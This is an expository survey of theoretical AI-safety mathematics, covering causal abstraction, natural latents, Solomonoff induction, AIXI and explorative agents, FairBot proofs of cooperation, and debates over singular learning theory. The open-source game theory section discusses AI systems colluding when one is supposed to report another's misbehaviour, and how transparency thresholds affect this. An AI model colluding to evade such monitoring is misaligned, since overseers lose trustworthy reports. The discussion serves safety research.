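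The choice of interventions also matters. One common test, which Lorenz and Tull formalise, replaces some of a network's internal values with the values they take on another input. The game agent learned to move right, but if every test input has the coin at the right end of the level, the explanation "the agent goes to the coin" could pass all the tests, because the squares that would distinguish going to the coin from moving right involve levels that nobody tried.

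### What a common language is worth

Defenders of this work can accept that many of its theorems are restatements. Lorenz and Tull argue that the field has many closely related definitions and no agreement about when to use each, so it needs a language for comparing them. Theirs does make the comparison easier. It shows that several published definitions require the same square and differ only in the queries they apply to the two models. Some cover setting variables to arbitrary values, others cover setting them to values taken from another input, and others cover counterfactuals. The same definition also applies to quantum circuits, where copying a variable is impossible in general and the usual causal models don't apply.

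They also value composability, the ability to build large results from small ones, and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has funded category theorists partly in the hope of achieving it. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) use composability to study several agents, each with its own causal model at its own level of detail. The task is to learn which models are abstractions of which. Because abstractions compose, this task can be split into a separate learning problem for each link in the network. They tested the method on a simulated trading system with five agents, built from real returns on industry portfolios, and report recovering the links with high precision.

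This is better evidence than a restatement, but the researchers built the correct network themselves before asking their method to recover it. The abstractions are also linear, so composing them only requires multiplying matrices.

Researchers also don't fully share a language yet. D'Acunto and colleagues, like Lorenz and Tull, treat a causal model as a functor, but between different categories. Lorenz and Tull leave the connection between the two approaches to future work.

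### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to answer which abstraction to choose with their own theory, built mainly from probability and information theory. They look for a hidden variable, which they call a natural latent, that makes the parts of the system independent of one another once we know it. We must also be able to work out the variable from any one part or, in a weaker version, from all the parts except one.

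Suppose two jars of jam come from the same batch, both are labeled with the batch date, and jars from one batch otherwise vary independently. The date is a natural latent because it can be read from either label and explains everything the jars have in common.

For a system with two parts, any two natural latents, A and B, contain the same information. We can read B from either part, and the two readings always agree. Once we know A, the parts are independent, so the readings are too. Two independent quantities can agree every time only if they are constant, so knowing A fixes B. By the same argument, knowing B fixes A. Two people, or a person and an AI system, who agree about the probabilities of what they observe would therefore arrive at equivalent natural latents.

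The argument still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. A standard inequality from information theory shows that the uncertainty about B given A is at most the sum of three quantities: the dependence that remains between the parts given A, the uncertainty about B given the first part, and the uncertainty about B given the second. If each is 0.01 bits, the total is at most 0.03 bits. So textbook tools gave this theory a bound for approximate cases, which Lorenz and Tull's framework doesn't yet have.

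Some systems have no exact natural latent. Suppose two yes-or-no variables are each equally likely to be yes or no and agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from either one alone, and knowing a constant doesn't make them independent. Other latents are exact only in a limit. A coin's tosses are independent given its bias, but estimating the bias of a nearly fair coin from 500 tosses leaves a standard error of about 0.02. The definition of a natural latent is also about probabilities rather than interventions, so finding one doesn't establish that setting it would have a well-defined effect.

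## Limit theorems about ideal reasoners, and their finite versions

After tossing a coin 500 times, we can calculate how far off our estimate of its bias is likely to be. Many theorems about ideal reasoners are harder to apply to a finite system, because they establish only what happens in the limit.

Suppose a learner's error tends to zero as the number of examples n grows, and we can tolerate an error of 0.01. We can't work out from the limit alone how many examples to collect. We need a rate. If the error is at most C/√n for some constant C, then a hundred times as many examples will cut the bound to a tenth. We also need the constant, because the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with 90,000 examples if C is 3, but only with 90 billion if C is 3,000. Finally, the assumptions must hold at the sizes we care about. A bound for independent examples may fail once the learner's actions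 affect which examples it gets.

Watanabe's free-energy formula gives a rate, but the size of its remainder is unknown. Richens and Everitt's algorithm needs unlimited queries to find exact switching points. Theorems about ideal reasoners from information theory, reinforcement learning and logic have other limitations.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Algorithmic information theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff used this idea in 1964 to define an ideal predictor. In 1978 he published convergence theorems, which later work such as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) cites.

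The predictor assigns a probability to each bit of a sequence before seeing it. It treats every program that could generate the sequence as a hypothesis, and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the true source is a program 1,000 bits long. Because this program has weight 2^(−1000), the predictor gives any sequence at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that the source gives it. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds the source's by at most 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, however long the sequence is. On each bit, the expected excess is at least twice the squared difference between the predictor's probability and the source's, so the expected sum of these squared differences is at most half of 693, or about 347. For a source of complexity K bits, the bound on this sum is (ln 2 / 2)K.

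This guarantee is better than those of most limit theorems because it has an explicit constant and holds for sequences of any length. Over a million predictions, the expected average squared error is at most 0.00035.

However, the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a short program can describe a device that outputs 0 for a trillion steps and 1 from then on, because "a trillion" takes few symbols to write. After a trillion zeros, the predictor is almost certain that the next bit is 0, so its squared error on that bit is close to 1, which the bound easily allows. An engineer who had watched a million good predictions therefore couldn't conclude that the errors were over.

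The engineer would also have trouble calculating the bound, because no program can compute K in general. Someone who already has a program for the source can use its length as an upper limit on K, but would have little need for the predictor.

K also depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of an interpreter that runs programs from one language in the other. If that interpreter is 10,000 bits long, a bound of 347 could become about 3,812. We can invent a language in which nearly every program must begin with a fixed password of a billion bits, which raises the bound to about 347 million. The choice of language doesn't matter in the limit, since the constant stays the same as the sequence grows, but it matters a great deal for a system that will make only a million predictions.

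The choice of reference machine can do more damage when the reasoner acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct reference machines under which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will lead to zero reward forever. As long as that policy earns a little reward, AIXI follows it and never sees evidence that this belief was wrong. A predictor is safer in this respect because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

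Much of the prediction guarantee holds without algorithmic information theory, because the derivation used only the prior weight of the true source. If we give N models equal prior weight, the same steps bound the total squared error by (ln N)/2, which is 6.9 for a million models. This version needs no reference machine, and a computer can run it if the models are simple enough. However, the true source must be one of the N models, whereas Solomonoff's list contains every computable source.

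### Agents that must try everything

An agent stuck with a false belief like AIXI's needs to explore. Strong asymptotic optimality is one way to require enough exploration. It means that in every environment in some class, the expected future reward of the agent's policy approaches the best any policy could achieve from the agent's current situation. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time.

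*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the strong requirement in all computable environments, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. The paper leaves open whether any agent could meet the requirement without that bound.

The phrase "from the agent's current situation" has the odd consequence that a destroyed agent counts as optimal. If pulling a lever destroys the agent, it gets no reward afterwards, but the best achievable reward is then also zero.

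In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that agents with this guarantee tend to end up in such situations. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and an agent that earns 0.7 per step has stopped pulling the lever. Some other computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far, but in that environment the next pull would bring a reward of 1 forever. The agent would have the same experiences there, so it would also leave the lever alone and keep earning 0.7, and would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. To have the guarantee, an agent must keep returning to the lever and, by the same reasoning, must try every other course of action infinitely often.

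If every pull carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand pulls is at most about 0.00004, and it tends to zero as the pulls continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if its destruction becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that nothing it does would still have an appreciable chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since an agent with real influence on the world can usually find a way to destroy itself. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. The theorem covers every conceivable event, so an accident that kills bystanders must also either happen or become inaccessible.

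The argument requires a very broad class of environments, including ones in which a lever that has always done harm suddenly brings paradise. It also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that recognised such an environment could stop exploring. They add that, even without this assumption, their results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time.

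The limit guarantee itself makes these agents unsafe. Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, but that assumption fails wherever there is a lever like this one. Cohen and colleagues instead settle for a weaker guarantee. Their agent explores with a mentor's help, and they prove only that its performance approaches the mentor's.

Their theorem about destruction is also a limit theorem, and it gives no rate. Suppose an agent pulls the lever at step t with probability 1/t, and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying it. If it survived, it would pull the lever infinitely often, so its eventual destruction is certain. But it makes only about 21 pulls in a billion steps, and has an 81% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival falls to one half only after around 10^30 steps. A designer can therefore infer from the theorem that asymptotic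 optimality is the wrong thing to ask for when some mistakes are permanent, but not that a particular agent will come to harm during its working life.

### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

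The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's code. For example, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. Critch (2016) calls such equality tests fragile.

A program called FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

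The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence φ, if we can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then we can prove φ (all proofs here are in Peano Arithmetic). For two FairBots, let φ be "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true. We can carry out this reasoning in Peano Arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem φ has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

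The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then φ" also has a proof.
2. We can check the proof of L step by step, so "L has a proof" has a proof as well.
3. Combining these gives a proof of φ, and by the theorem's hypothesis φ is then true.
4. We have now shown that if L has a proof, then φ. This is what L asserts, so we have proved L.
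5. L therefore has a proof, and φ follows.

### A limited search

FairBot may search forever, but a real program has limited time. Critch's version, FairBot(k), considers only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem isn't enough for this program, because the proof it guarantees could be longer than k symbols.

Critch's bounded theorem is about a family of sentences, one for each k. It assumes a single general proof that, for every large k, the kth sentence is true if it has a proof within k symbols. It concludes that the kth sentence does have such a proof for every k above some threshold. This is plausible because the general reasoning has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes only about 20 binary digits when k is a million. The limit k therefore grows much faster than the length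 of the proof we need. The theorem implies that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate once k is large enough.

The gap that an AI model found in July 2026 was in the published proof of this theorem. Levine identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also proposed a repair. He doesn't describe the gap, but one of his open problems is to prove the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, which suggests that the gap concerned growth rates. The argument takes place inside the proof system, so k must outgrow the proof lengths and the system must be able to prove that it does.

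The version that Levine reports as verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, used a specially designed proof calculus. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved the bounded theorem in Lean for a concrete extension of Peano Arithmetic. The hardest part was step 2 above, in which a proof system verifies its own proofs. Critch had assumed that the length of this verification grows at most in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove only a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem.

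AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, about 96,000 of them for this step. Lean checks each proof, so we don't have to trust the agents, but someone still has to confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should. The work also exposed an unrelated mistake by Critch, Dennis and Russell, who stated in 2022 that a certain program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the first program defects against every opponent when k is large.

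### The missing threshold

We now have a checked proof that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate for all sufficiently large k, but nobody knows how large is sufficient. Part of the argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without giving its length. For the same reason, Duclaux and colleagues don't have an explicit threshold even for FairBot(k) against a program that always cooperates.

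A polynomial bound of degree 16 can imply a very large threshold for k. If the proof to be verified has log₂ k symbols, such a bound could allow (log₂ k)^16 symbols for verifying it, which is more than k until k reaches about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far smaller, since the shortest proof may be much shorter than the bound allows. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with two simple programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

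A defector can't exploit FairBot(k) at any k, because FairBot(k) cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and what it proves is true. A designer who limits proofs to a million symbols therefore knows that FairBot(k) is safe from exploitation, but not whether it will cooperate with its own copy.

Duclaux and colleagues found another result that holds at every k. CupodBot(k) reverses FairBot's rule, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, each program becomes the other, and every proof becomes a valid proof of the same length. So when the two programs meet, they must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. For their proof system, this settles a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open, and it doesn't require Löb's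 theorem.

Other matches remain undecided even for very large k. Suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It will cooperate with FairBot(k), but only because its search fails. FairBot(k) will cooperate in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open problem in logic.

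An agent that can't finish a proof could still use probabilities. Logical induction assigns prices to unproved sentences so that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profits. A trader may still make a large finite profit, so this too is a guarantee about the limit.

Simulation is a simpler way to get cooperation, and its constants are known. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response and copies it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends the first time a program cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate. The chain has an average length of 20, and exceeds 200 with a probability of about 0.00004. A program that always defects gains an average of only 0.15 against this one, when it could have gained 2 by cooperating. Unlike FairBot, the simulating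 program is exploitable 5% of the time, but we can calculate its average loss. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the approach based on Löb's theorem.

Both approaches assume that each program can read or run the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. They measure transparency on a scale from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). In one experiment with eight programs, each program cooperates if at least 80% of the probability falls on opponents it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, both players defect in every equilibrium. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it when more successful programs become more common.

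Such cooperation is collusion if one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, so the designer may want to keep transparency below the threshold. However, the value of 0.48 applies only to these eight toy programs, and Duclaux and colleagues never ran the proof searches, which would be impractical. Instead, they used the outcomes for sufficiently large k, and assumed that the search would fail where an outcome was undecided.

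## Exactly solvable models and the large-sample formula

Watanabe's free-energy formula, like the theorem about FairBot(k), has no stated threshold, so we don't know how large the number of examples n must be for the formula to be accurate. For a few simple models, we can calculate the free energy exactly at every n and compare it with the formula.

For the line y = abx with a true slope of zero, λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so the formula gives the penalty for not knowing the parameters, F − nS, as ½ log n − log log n + R. At n = 1,000,000, the first term is 6.9 and the second is 2.6, so the penalty is 4.3 plus a remainder R of unspecified size.

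To find R, we ignore the noise in the sample, so that the data are e^(−na²b²) times as probable under (a, b) as under the truth. The cost is then minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−na²b²) over the square from −1 to 1. Only the product u = |ab| matters, and under a uniform prior its density is log(1/u) between 0 and 1. Substituting u = t/√n in the integral gives a cost of

½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) + 0.81,

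with a negligible error once n is above 100. At a million examples this is 4.96, so R is 0.68. At a thousand examples R is 0.56, and it never exceeds 0.81. In a real sample R also has a random part. For a regular model with d parameters, Levine gives its limit as minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of √(d/2).

The formula works well here, although the effective coefficient approaches ½ slowly. This coefficient, the amount by which the cost rises when log n rises by one, is ½ − 1/(log n + 1.96). It is 0.39 at a thousand examples, 0.44 at a million and only 0.47 at a trillion.

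### Twenty layers

A linear network with twenty layers of one unit each computes y = a₁a₂…a₂₀x. If the true slope is zero, λ is still 1/2, but m is 20. At a million examples the formula gives 6.9 − 19 × 2.6, or about −43, plus R. The true value, again ignoring noise, can't be negative and is less than 0.001. It is this small because a product of twenty numbers between −1 and 1 is nearly always tiny, so almost every setting of the weights fits a million examples.

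The exact share of settings whose product is at most s in absolute value is s times the sum of (log 1/s)^j / j! for j from 0 to 19. The formula went wrong because it keeps only the j = 19 term, which is larger than the j = 18 term only when log(1/s) exceeds 19. Since s is about 1/√n, n must exceed e^38, or about 3 × 10^16. With L layers the threshold is e^(2(L−1)), which grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

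### A nearly singular loss

Adding a small penalty on large weights changes the two-parameter loss to K = a²b² + δ(a² + b²), with δ = 0.001. The loss is then lowest only at the origin, where it curves upward in every direction, so λ = 1 and m = 1, as in any regular model with two parameters. The same is true for every positive δ, however small.

At finite n, the settings that matter are those with K below about 1/n. Along either arm of the old cross, K is δ times the squared distance from the origin, so the ends of the arms start to exceed this threshold at n = 1/δ, or 1,000. The loss is roughly bowl-shaped only within about √δ of the origin, where K is around δ², so the settings that matter aren't confined to that region until n is about 1/δ², or a million.

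Between these two values the region is a cross with shrinking arms. Its area is roughly n^(−1/2) times log(1/(nδ²)), so the power is still 1/2. But the logarithm now falls as n grows, whereas in the exact cross it rose, and this pushes the effective coefficient above 1/2 well before a million examples. The exact integrals give these values:

| Examples n | Effective coefficient, δ = 0 | Effective coefficient, δ = 0.001 |
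| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The model therefore shifts gradually from singular to regular behaviour, and over several powers of ten neither value of λ describes it well.

The correct formula is less accurate for the cost itself. At a million examples the cost is 7.3, but the formula's leading term, with λ = 1, is 13.8. The formula for the exact cross gives 4.3, which is closer even though its λ is wrong, and it stays closer until n reaches about 900 million. Laplace's method, which is simpler, does better than either. It replaces the loss with its second-order approximation, which supplies the missing constant, log(4δ/π) = −6.7, and so estimates the cost at 7.1. At 10,000 examples, however, it gives 2.5 when the true cost is 3.7.

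The error also grows with the size of the model. A thousand separate copies of this example have 2,000 parameters. At a million examples, their true total is 7,300, while the leading term is 13,816, so the remainder is about −6,500. The remainder stays bounded as n grows, as the theorem requires, but it is proportional to the number of parameters.

### Vaintrob's objections

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published on measuring the learning coefficient, makes a general argument from effects like these in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). He accepts that, for a fixed network and data source, the formula is correct for Bayesian learning once n is large enough, but he doubts that n is ever large enough for networks of realistic size.

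One of his objections is that the singularity must be exact. Among all possible loss functions, those with a nontrivial singularity have measure zero, so a random small change will almost certainly destroy the singularity, as δ did above. Real networks have many sources of such changes, including approximating one function with another, such as a polynomial with sigmoids, and storing numbers with limited precision. Vaintrob therefore expects the true limit for a real network to be the regular one, apart from small corrections.

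Those corrections come from symmetries of the architecture, which remain however the data change. If the true slope of y = abx is 0.01 instead of zero, the best settings form the curve ab = 0.01 rather than a single point, and λ is still 1/2. Levine considers such structural directions the main reason λ falls below half the parameter count, but Vaintrob thinks they are minor compared with the effects researchers measure.

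Vaintrob also objects that the theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while n goes to infinity, whereas real networks have very many parameters. He argues that in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula is exponential in some power of the parameter count, and the idealised loss must match the true one to a similar precision. He doesn't derive this bound, but the twenty-layer network shows that exponential thresholds occur. He concedes that these objections are not decisive by themselves, because many complex systems reach their limiting behaviour long before the worst-case threshold. He asks instead whether some singular loss approximates the real one well enough to predict Bayesian learning at the sizes we care about.

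*The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* gives an early partial answer to the objection about exactness. In it, Watanabe and Amari considered a true function that lies close to a singularity but not on it. Their model multiplies one weight a by N other weights, and its singular settings all give the zero function. They placed the true function at a distance c/n from the zero function, measured by expected loss, so that collecting more data never settles whether the true function is zero. The coefficient in the generalisation error is then 1/2 at c = 0 and approaches the regular value N/2 as c grows. (These values are half those in the paper, whose λ is twice the usual one.)

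For a truth at a fixed small distance D, c is nD. The singular value is therefore a reasonable guide while n is far below 1/D, even though the truth is not exactly singular. This weakens the measure-zero objection. But the coefficient doesn't always approach the regular value, N/2, from below. With two weights it exceeds N/2 once c is above about 4, and with three it does so for c between about 7 and 23. With four or more weights it stays below N/2 for every c.

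Watanabe and Amari also found that choosing a model by free energy can give worse predictions here. For any fixed c, the model that always outputs zero has the lower free energy once n is large enough. If N = 6 and c = 10, that model's expected excess loss is 10/n, while the larger model's is below 3/n.

### Factorising a matrix

One of Vaintrob's two test cases is a network that multiplies two matrices, W_in and W_out, to match a fixed target matrix. Kurumadani credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with the exact values of λ for such two-layer linear networks, and Aoyagi with those for deeper linear networks and for networks with ReLU activations. Before Aoyagi's work appeared, Murfet highlighted its implication that λ stays bounded however many layers the linear network has. λ also stays bounded for the twenty-layer network, where it is 1/2 at any depth, and that network shows why a bounded λ doesn't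 make the formula accurate.

The exact values also let us measure how far a singularity lowers λ below half the parameter count. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a large network by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Suppose the frozen matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the product has rank at most 8. B and A then have 65,536 parameters, and half of that is 32,768. If the data determine the whole product and the best update has rank 8, the only redundancy is that multiplying B by an invertible 8 by 8 matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. This removes 64 directions, so λ is 32,736, which is 0.1% below half the parameter count.

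The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. If the best update is exactly zero, λ is only 16,376. The best settings are then all pairs with BA = 0. The largest family of these pairs, in which A and B each have rank 4, satisfies 32,752 independent constraints, and λ is half that number. Kurumadani's general upper bound is close, at 16,384. The architecture's own symmetry therefore accounts for very little of the reduction in λ, nearly all of which depends on the target having singular values that are exactly zero.

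The singular values of trained weight matrices don't divide cleanly into zero and nonzero. Vaintrob cites evidence that most of them roughly follow a power law, with the ith value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the singular formula, we would have to pick a cutoff, treat the values below it as zero, and assume that n is large enough to resolve every value above it. With α = 0.4 and a largest value of 1, the 100th value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. If data resolve a value s when n is well above 1/s², which is about 40 for both, then no n is large enough to resolve the 100th value but small enough to treat the 101st as zero.

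For this network the exact Bayesian prediction depends only on the singular values, so Vaintrob can compare it with the singular formula. He reports that no cutoff works at any n and that the formula gets even the power law in n wrong. He calls this example "particularly damning". However, he omits most of the calculation, and he calls the step from a real network to a matrix factorisation, which freezes every other layer, "sketchy".

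In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) make that step more carefully for LoRA itself. They approximate the pretrained network as linear in small changes to its weights. Whether a change is detectable from the data depends on a covariance matrix built from the inputs to the adapted layer and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer. If this matrix is nondegenerate along the relevant low-rank directions, LoRA has the same λ as the two-layer linear network. If it is degenerate along them, more settings are indistinguishable and λ can differ. In their experiments on transformers and simpler networks, the matrix varied strongly from layer to layer, and it could be degenerate overall but nondegenerate along the relevant directions.

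This connects the exact values to a method that engineers use, provided the linear approximation holds. It doesn't answer Vaintrob's objection about the power law, since λ still describes the limit of infinite data.

### Modular addition

Vaintrob's other test case is a network that learns to add whole numbers modulo p, so that sums wrap round to zero at p. Such networks often show grokking, meaning they fit their training data early but start to generalise only much later, and abruptly. Vaintrob relies on a mean-field analysis of Bayesian learning for this task. In physics, a mean-field theory replaces the interactions among many objects with their average effect. In a wide network with one hidden layer, it describes the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of following each neuron. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that this differs from the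 neural tangent kernel, an older infinite-width theory in which individual weights hardly move and the network learns no new features.

According to Vaintrob, the calculation shows that each neuron's incoming weights behave, to first order, like an independent sample from one fixed distribution. The neurons' errors average out, so no neuron needs to be exact. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by a numerical integral that need not be rational, unlike Watanabe's λ, which always is. Vaintrob adds that experiments with noisy gradient sampling confirm the prediction, and that in an idealised setting it holds as long as n is below some exponential in the number of neurons.

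Neither the irrational value nor the effective coefficient of 0.90 in the perturbed example is a learning coefficient, so neither contradicts Watanabe's theorem, which still holds for the perturbed model. The stronger evidence is that mean-field theory correctly predicts the free energy in the range where the experiments were done, without using singularities. But mean-field theory also relies on a limit, of large width rather than of large data as in Watanabe's theorem, and Vaintrob acknowledges that it too is an approximation.

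Modular addition also has a version in which the singularities are exact. Levine describes a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. If p is odd and the network has at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons, it can fit every sum perfectly. In one kind of perfect solution, each neuron uses waves of a single frequency. It is not known whether, near such a solution, every perfect solution with the smallest local coefficient also has this form. The open cases start with p = 5 and nine neurons. An answer would describe the limit of infinite data, and Vaintrob's argument suggests that a wide network would need an enormous n to approach that limit.

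*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Vaintrob's, using Watanabe's expansion to treat grokking as a choice between basins of the loss. Both accounts could be right, but at different network widths and amounts of data.

### Replies and finite-data versions

In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one defender of the theory answers similar objections. The defender denies that the theory is about infinite data, saying that most of its difficult mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss, and that Watanabe's textbooks contain examples where the predicted effects appear at moderate n. The defender accepts that the size of the lower-order terms is unknown at any given n, but points out that the same is true of the Laplace approximations used very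 successfully throughout applied mathematics, and that only experiments can establish when an expansion is valid.

A critic in the same discussion replies that we can also solve particular cases or estimate the neglected terms, as the examples above do. The critic guesses that networks with many more parameters than examples already generalise when n is too small for the leading terms to dominate. The critic also describes a kind of Bayesian learning that the theory doesn't obviously cover, in which we keep every parameter setting whose outputs match the training labels to within a fixed tolerance and discard the rest. The settings we keep fill a region of full dimension, with no singularity inside it to analyse.

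Besides the PAC-Bayes version of the theory, recent work addresses a practical finite-data problem, how to estimate λ. The usual method of estimating it from several temperatures assumes that the average total loss is linear in 1/β, where β multiplies the loss in the tempered posterior. At finite n this relation can be curved, especially in deep models, so the estimate depends on which temperatures the experimenter picks. Ferry and colleagues fit a quadratic instead, which reduces this dependence but doesn't bound the remaining error.

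Some identities hold at every n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* derives one: the free energy equals the average total loss under the posterior plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the data have changed our beliefs about the parameters. In the perturbed example with n at one million, the total of 7.3 consists of 0.9 from excess loss and 6.4 from this divergence. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets a second constant in Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation, as the curvature of the free energy as a function of β. Physicists call the corresponding quantity in a material its specific heat.

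Vaintrob's position is close to this physical reading. He values the measurements made in singular learning theory, including his own work with Nina Panickssery, in which the estimated coefficient tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned for modular addition. He regards these measurements as thermodynamic quantities that remain informative where the expansion around a singularity fails. He would like researchers to call them by names such as free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility, and to stop presenting the results as confirmation of Watanabe's formula. He still hopes that singularities will explain learning in some smaller set of variables than the weights, though nobody has yet identified those variables.

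## Whether gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian theory

Watanabe's formula describes the posterior over all parameter settings, but engineers don't usually sample from it. They start at one random setting and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the loss, so a training run follows a single path and ends at one setting.

Gradient descent and the Bayesian theory can give very different results when we fit the line y = abx to data with a true slope of zero. The best settings are those where a or b is zero, which form two axes that cross at a = b = 0. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 and a million examples, and ignoring noise in the sample, 42% of the posterior lies where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero. That region covers only 1% of the square. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leaves a² − b² unchanged because a² and b² always fall at the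 same rate. A run that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 therefore ends at a = 0.74 and b = 0. If we pick starting points uniformly from the square, only 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, and the resulting noise might eventually move a run along the axes. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses such motion for small learning rates, but leaves open whether a broader notion of singularity could explain motion among settings that are only nearly optimal. A run may also stop before the noise has moved it far. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) relates the theory's long-run quantities to the time a noisy process takes to move from one low-loss region to another.

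### A polynomial with fifteen parameters

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the learning coefficient λ doesn't explain why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still generalise well from limited data, because a function with a small λ need not be simple. This objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner.

His example is a model that learns polynomials of degree four. In the corrected version, the constant term is a product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is a product of four others, and so on down to a single parameter for x⁴, which makes 15 in all. The only data point is (1, 1), so the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. If we represent x⁴ by setting all the parameters it doesn't use to zero, we can vary any one of those 14 without changing the function. If we represent the constant the same way,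 we can vary any one of only nine. Most people would guess that the learner favours the constant, but Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the smaller λ and that the learner will favour it. He says the same would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

His conclusion about λ isn't quite right. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, the loss near either function behaves like a sum of five squared errors. Each contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for both. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so settings near x⁴ are still more plentiful, but only by a power of a logarithm.

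A smaller model, f(x) = u² + vx⁴, fixes the example. Near x⁴ the loss behaves like u⁴ + (v − 1)², so λ = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Near the constant 1, u is close to 1 or −1 and the loss is approximately quadratic in both parameters, so λ = 1. If we allow a total squared error of 0.0001 in the coefficients, the parameter settings near x⁴ cover about 11 times the area of those near the constant. So Skalse's main point still holds. Whether a small λ goes with simplicity depends on the parameter-function map, the rule that turns a parameter setting into a function.

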